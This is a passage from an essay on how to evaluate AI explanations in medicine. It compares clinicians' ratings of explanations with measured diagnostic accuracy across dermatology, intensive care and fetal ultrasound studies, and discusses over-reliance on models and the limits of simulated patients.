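The correlation may also depend on the model's accuracy. The model was far more accurate than the clinicians, so clinicians who followed it because the explanations persuaded them would usually improve. Their ratings may reflect only how persuasive they found the explanations. With a less accurate model, the same clinicians might have given the same ratings and made larger errors. To test this, researchers would need enough cases in which the clinician's first estimate was better than the model's.

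Before and after the study, the clinicians rated how comfortable they would be using such tools in their own practice. The mean fell from 4.30 to 3.50 out of 5, even though their estimates had become much more accurate. The fall was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the team also tested several other statements. The change in ratings spans the whole study, so we can't attribute it to the explanations alone.

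### Skin conditions and written reasons

*Nature Medicine* published a much larger experiment in August 2026. The details here come from the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, the researchers tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, with 320 medical students for comparison. Each participant looked at 12 images and made two decisions about each.

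Each participant saw the diagnostic model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images or written reasons. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, wrote the reasons. Like the language model in Hou and Wang's survey, it received the predicted diagnosis but no information about how the diagnostic model had reached it. Half the participants made a decision before seeing the AI output, and half saw the output first.

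Members of the public had to tell harmless moles from melanoma. With advice that was right for 10 of the 12 images, their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Written reasons increased the effect of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the advice was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with written reasons and by 8.6 with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with written reasons and by 14.6 with the prediction alone.

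The physicians had a harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses, and the advice was right about 79% of the time. Without help, their first diagnosis was correct for only 11.5% of images. These are the gains with each display:

| Display | Gain in correct first diagnoses (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | 25.8 |
| With a heat map | 21.6 |
| With similar images | 21.0 |
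| With written reasons | 17.7 |

HospiMedica's news report *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes clinicians as performing best with the prediction alone. Their average was highest with that display, but in the preprint it was not significantly higher than their average with written reasons. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for written reasons to a 4.4-point advantage.

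Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. They may be partly right, since the medical students deferred to the AI model more often on the same task. But the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it had little room to fall. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the model's has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. Counting how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnosis would be a better test of resilience.

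The order of the decisions also seemed to matter. Among physicians who got written reasons, the share that the researchers classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI output came before any unaided decision. Asking for an unaided decision first may therefore protect against over-reliance, so an experiment that does this may underestimate over-reliance in a hospital whose software doesn't ask for one.

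Physicians also rated the explanations on four seven-point statements, including one about whether the explanations helped them understand how the AI system worked. That statement is closer to an understandability rating than the question in the intensive care study. The ratings did not significantly predict how much a physician's accuracy improved. But if the score was the sum of the four answers, the 95% interval for the difference in improvement between the lowest and highest possible scores runs from −7 to +38 percentage points, so ratings may still predict improvement quite well.

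Explanations sometimes improve decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust and confidence, but not their accuracy. A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over predictions alone. If the team in the first study had measured only trust and confidence, they would not have known that the improvement in accuracy was still uncertain.

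### Problems that decision experiments miss

Defenders of ratings can fairly reply that a good decision experiment doesn't show whether clinicians will use the model. Participants look at the advice because the researcher puts it in front of them, but clinicians on a ward can ignore it.

In the fetal age study, one sonographer's error rose by 4.4 days in the last stage. The sonographer, who had previously agreed with the model 97% of the time, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and had stopped revealing the predictions. A reader with only the error figures might conclude instead that the explanations had misled the sonographer. Redesigning the display could fix the loss of interest, whereas training in how to spot wrong predictions would not.

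Other comments described faults in the display. One clinician found that the boxes and heat maps were often unrelated to the test image, and that the matched images sometimes showed the head in a different position. A developer can act on this feedback straight away, and could not get it from the average error of 14.3 days.

The intensive care study also asked doctors how likely they were to use an AI system for sepsis prescriptions. Doctors in training averaged 2.55 out of 5 and senior doctors averaged 2.16, even though the recommendations had just changed their doses. A hospital that looked only at the doses would overestimate how willingly its staff would adopt the system. Decision experiments are also expensive, so it makes sense to use a few ratings and interviews first to find confusing displays.

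This is a good reason to collect ratings, but not to treat high ratings as a sign of safety. Participants in the X-ray study would probably have been glad to adopt the text explanations. If an explanation encourages over-reliance, its popularity makes the problem worse because more clinicians will use it.

### The limits of simulated patients

All of these experiments used simulated decisions, which differ from real ones in ways that could affect reliance. The intensive care doctors spent about 80 seconds on each patient and never found out how the patient responded to the dose. The physicians in the skin study had a photograph but no medical history and couldn't examine anyone, which must have contributed to their low accuracy. Sonographers normally calculate fetal age from measurements, so estimating it by eye was unfamiliar to them.

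The errors were also unusually common. Clinicians may become suspicious of a model that is wrong on 30% of X-rays but stop checking one that is right for weeks at a time, so experiments could underestimate over-reliance. They could also overestimate it, because a careless answer in an experiment harms nobody. We don't know which effect is larger, and the answer may well differ between a busy emergency department and a quiet clinic.

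Simulation is still the only acceptable way to test deliberately wrong advice, since researchers can't give such advice to doctors treating real patients. Once a model is in use, a hospital can add evidence from its own records. For a sample of patients, the software can require clinicians to enter a decision before it shows the prediction, then record whether they open the explanation and what their final decision is. These records would measure both reliance and adoption over months rather than a single afternoon.

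However, real records make it harder to tell when the advice was wrong. A patient with a high predicted risk of death may survive because doctors acted on the warning. The prediction would then look like a false alarm, for the same reason that asthma looked harmless in the pneumonia data.
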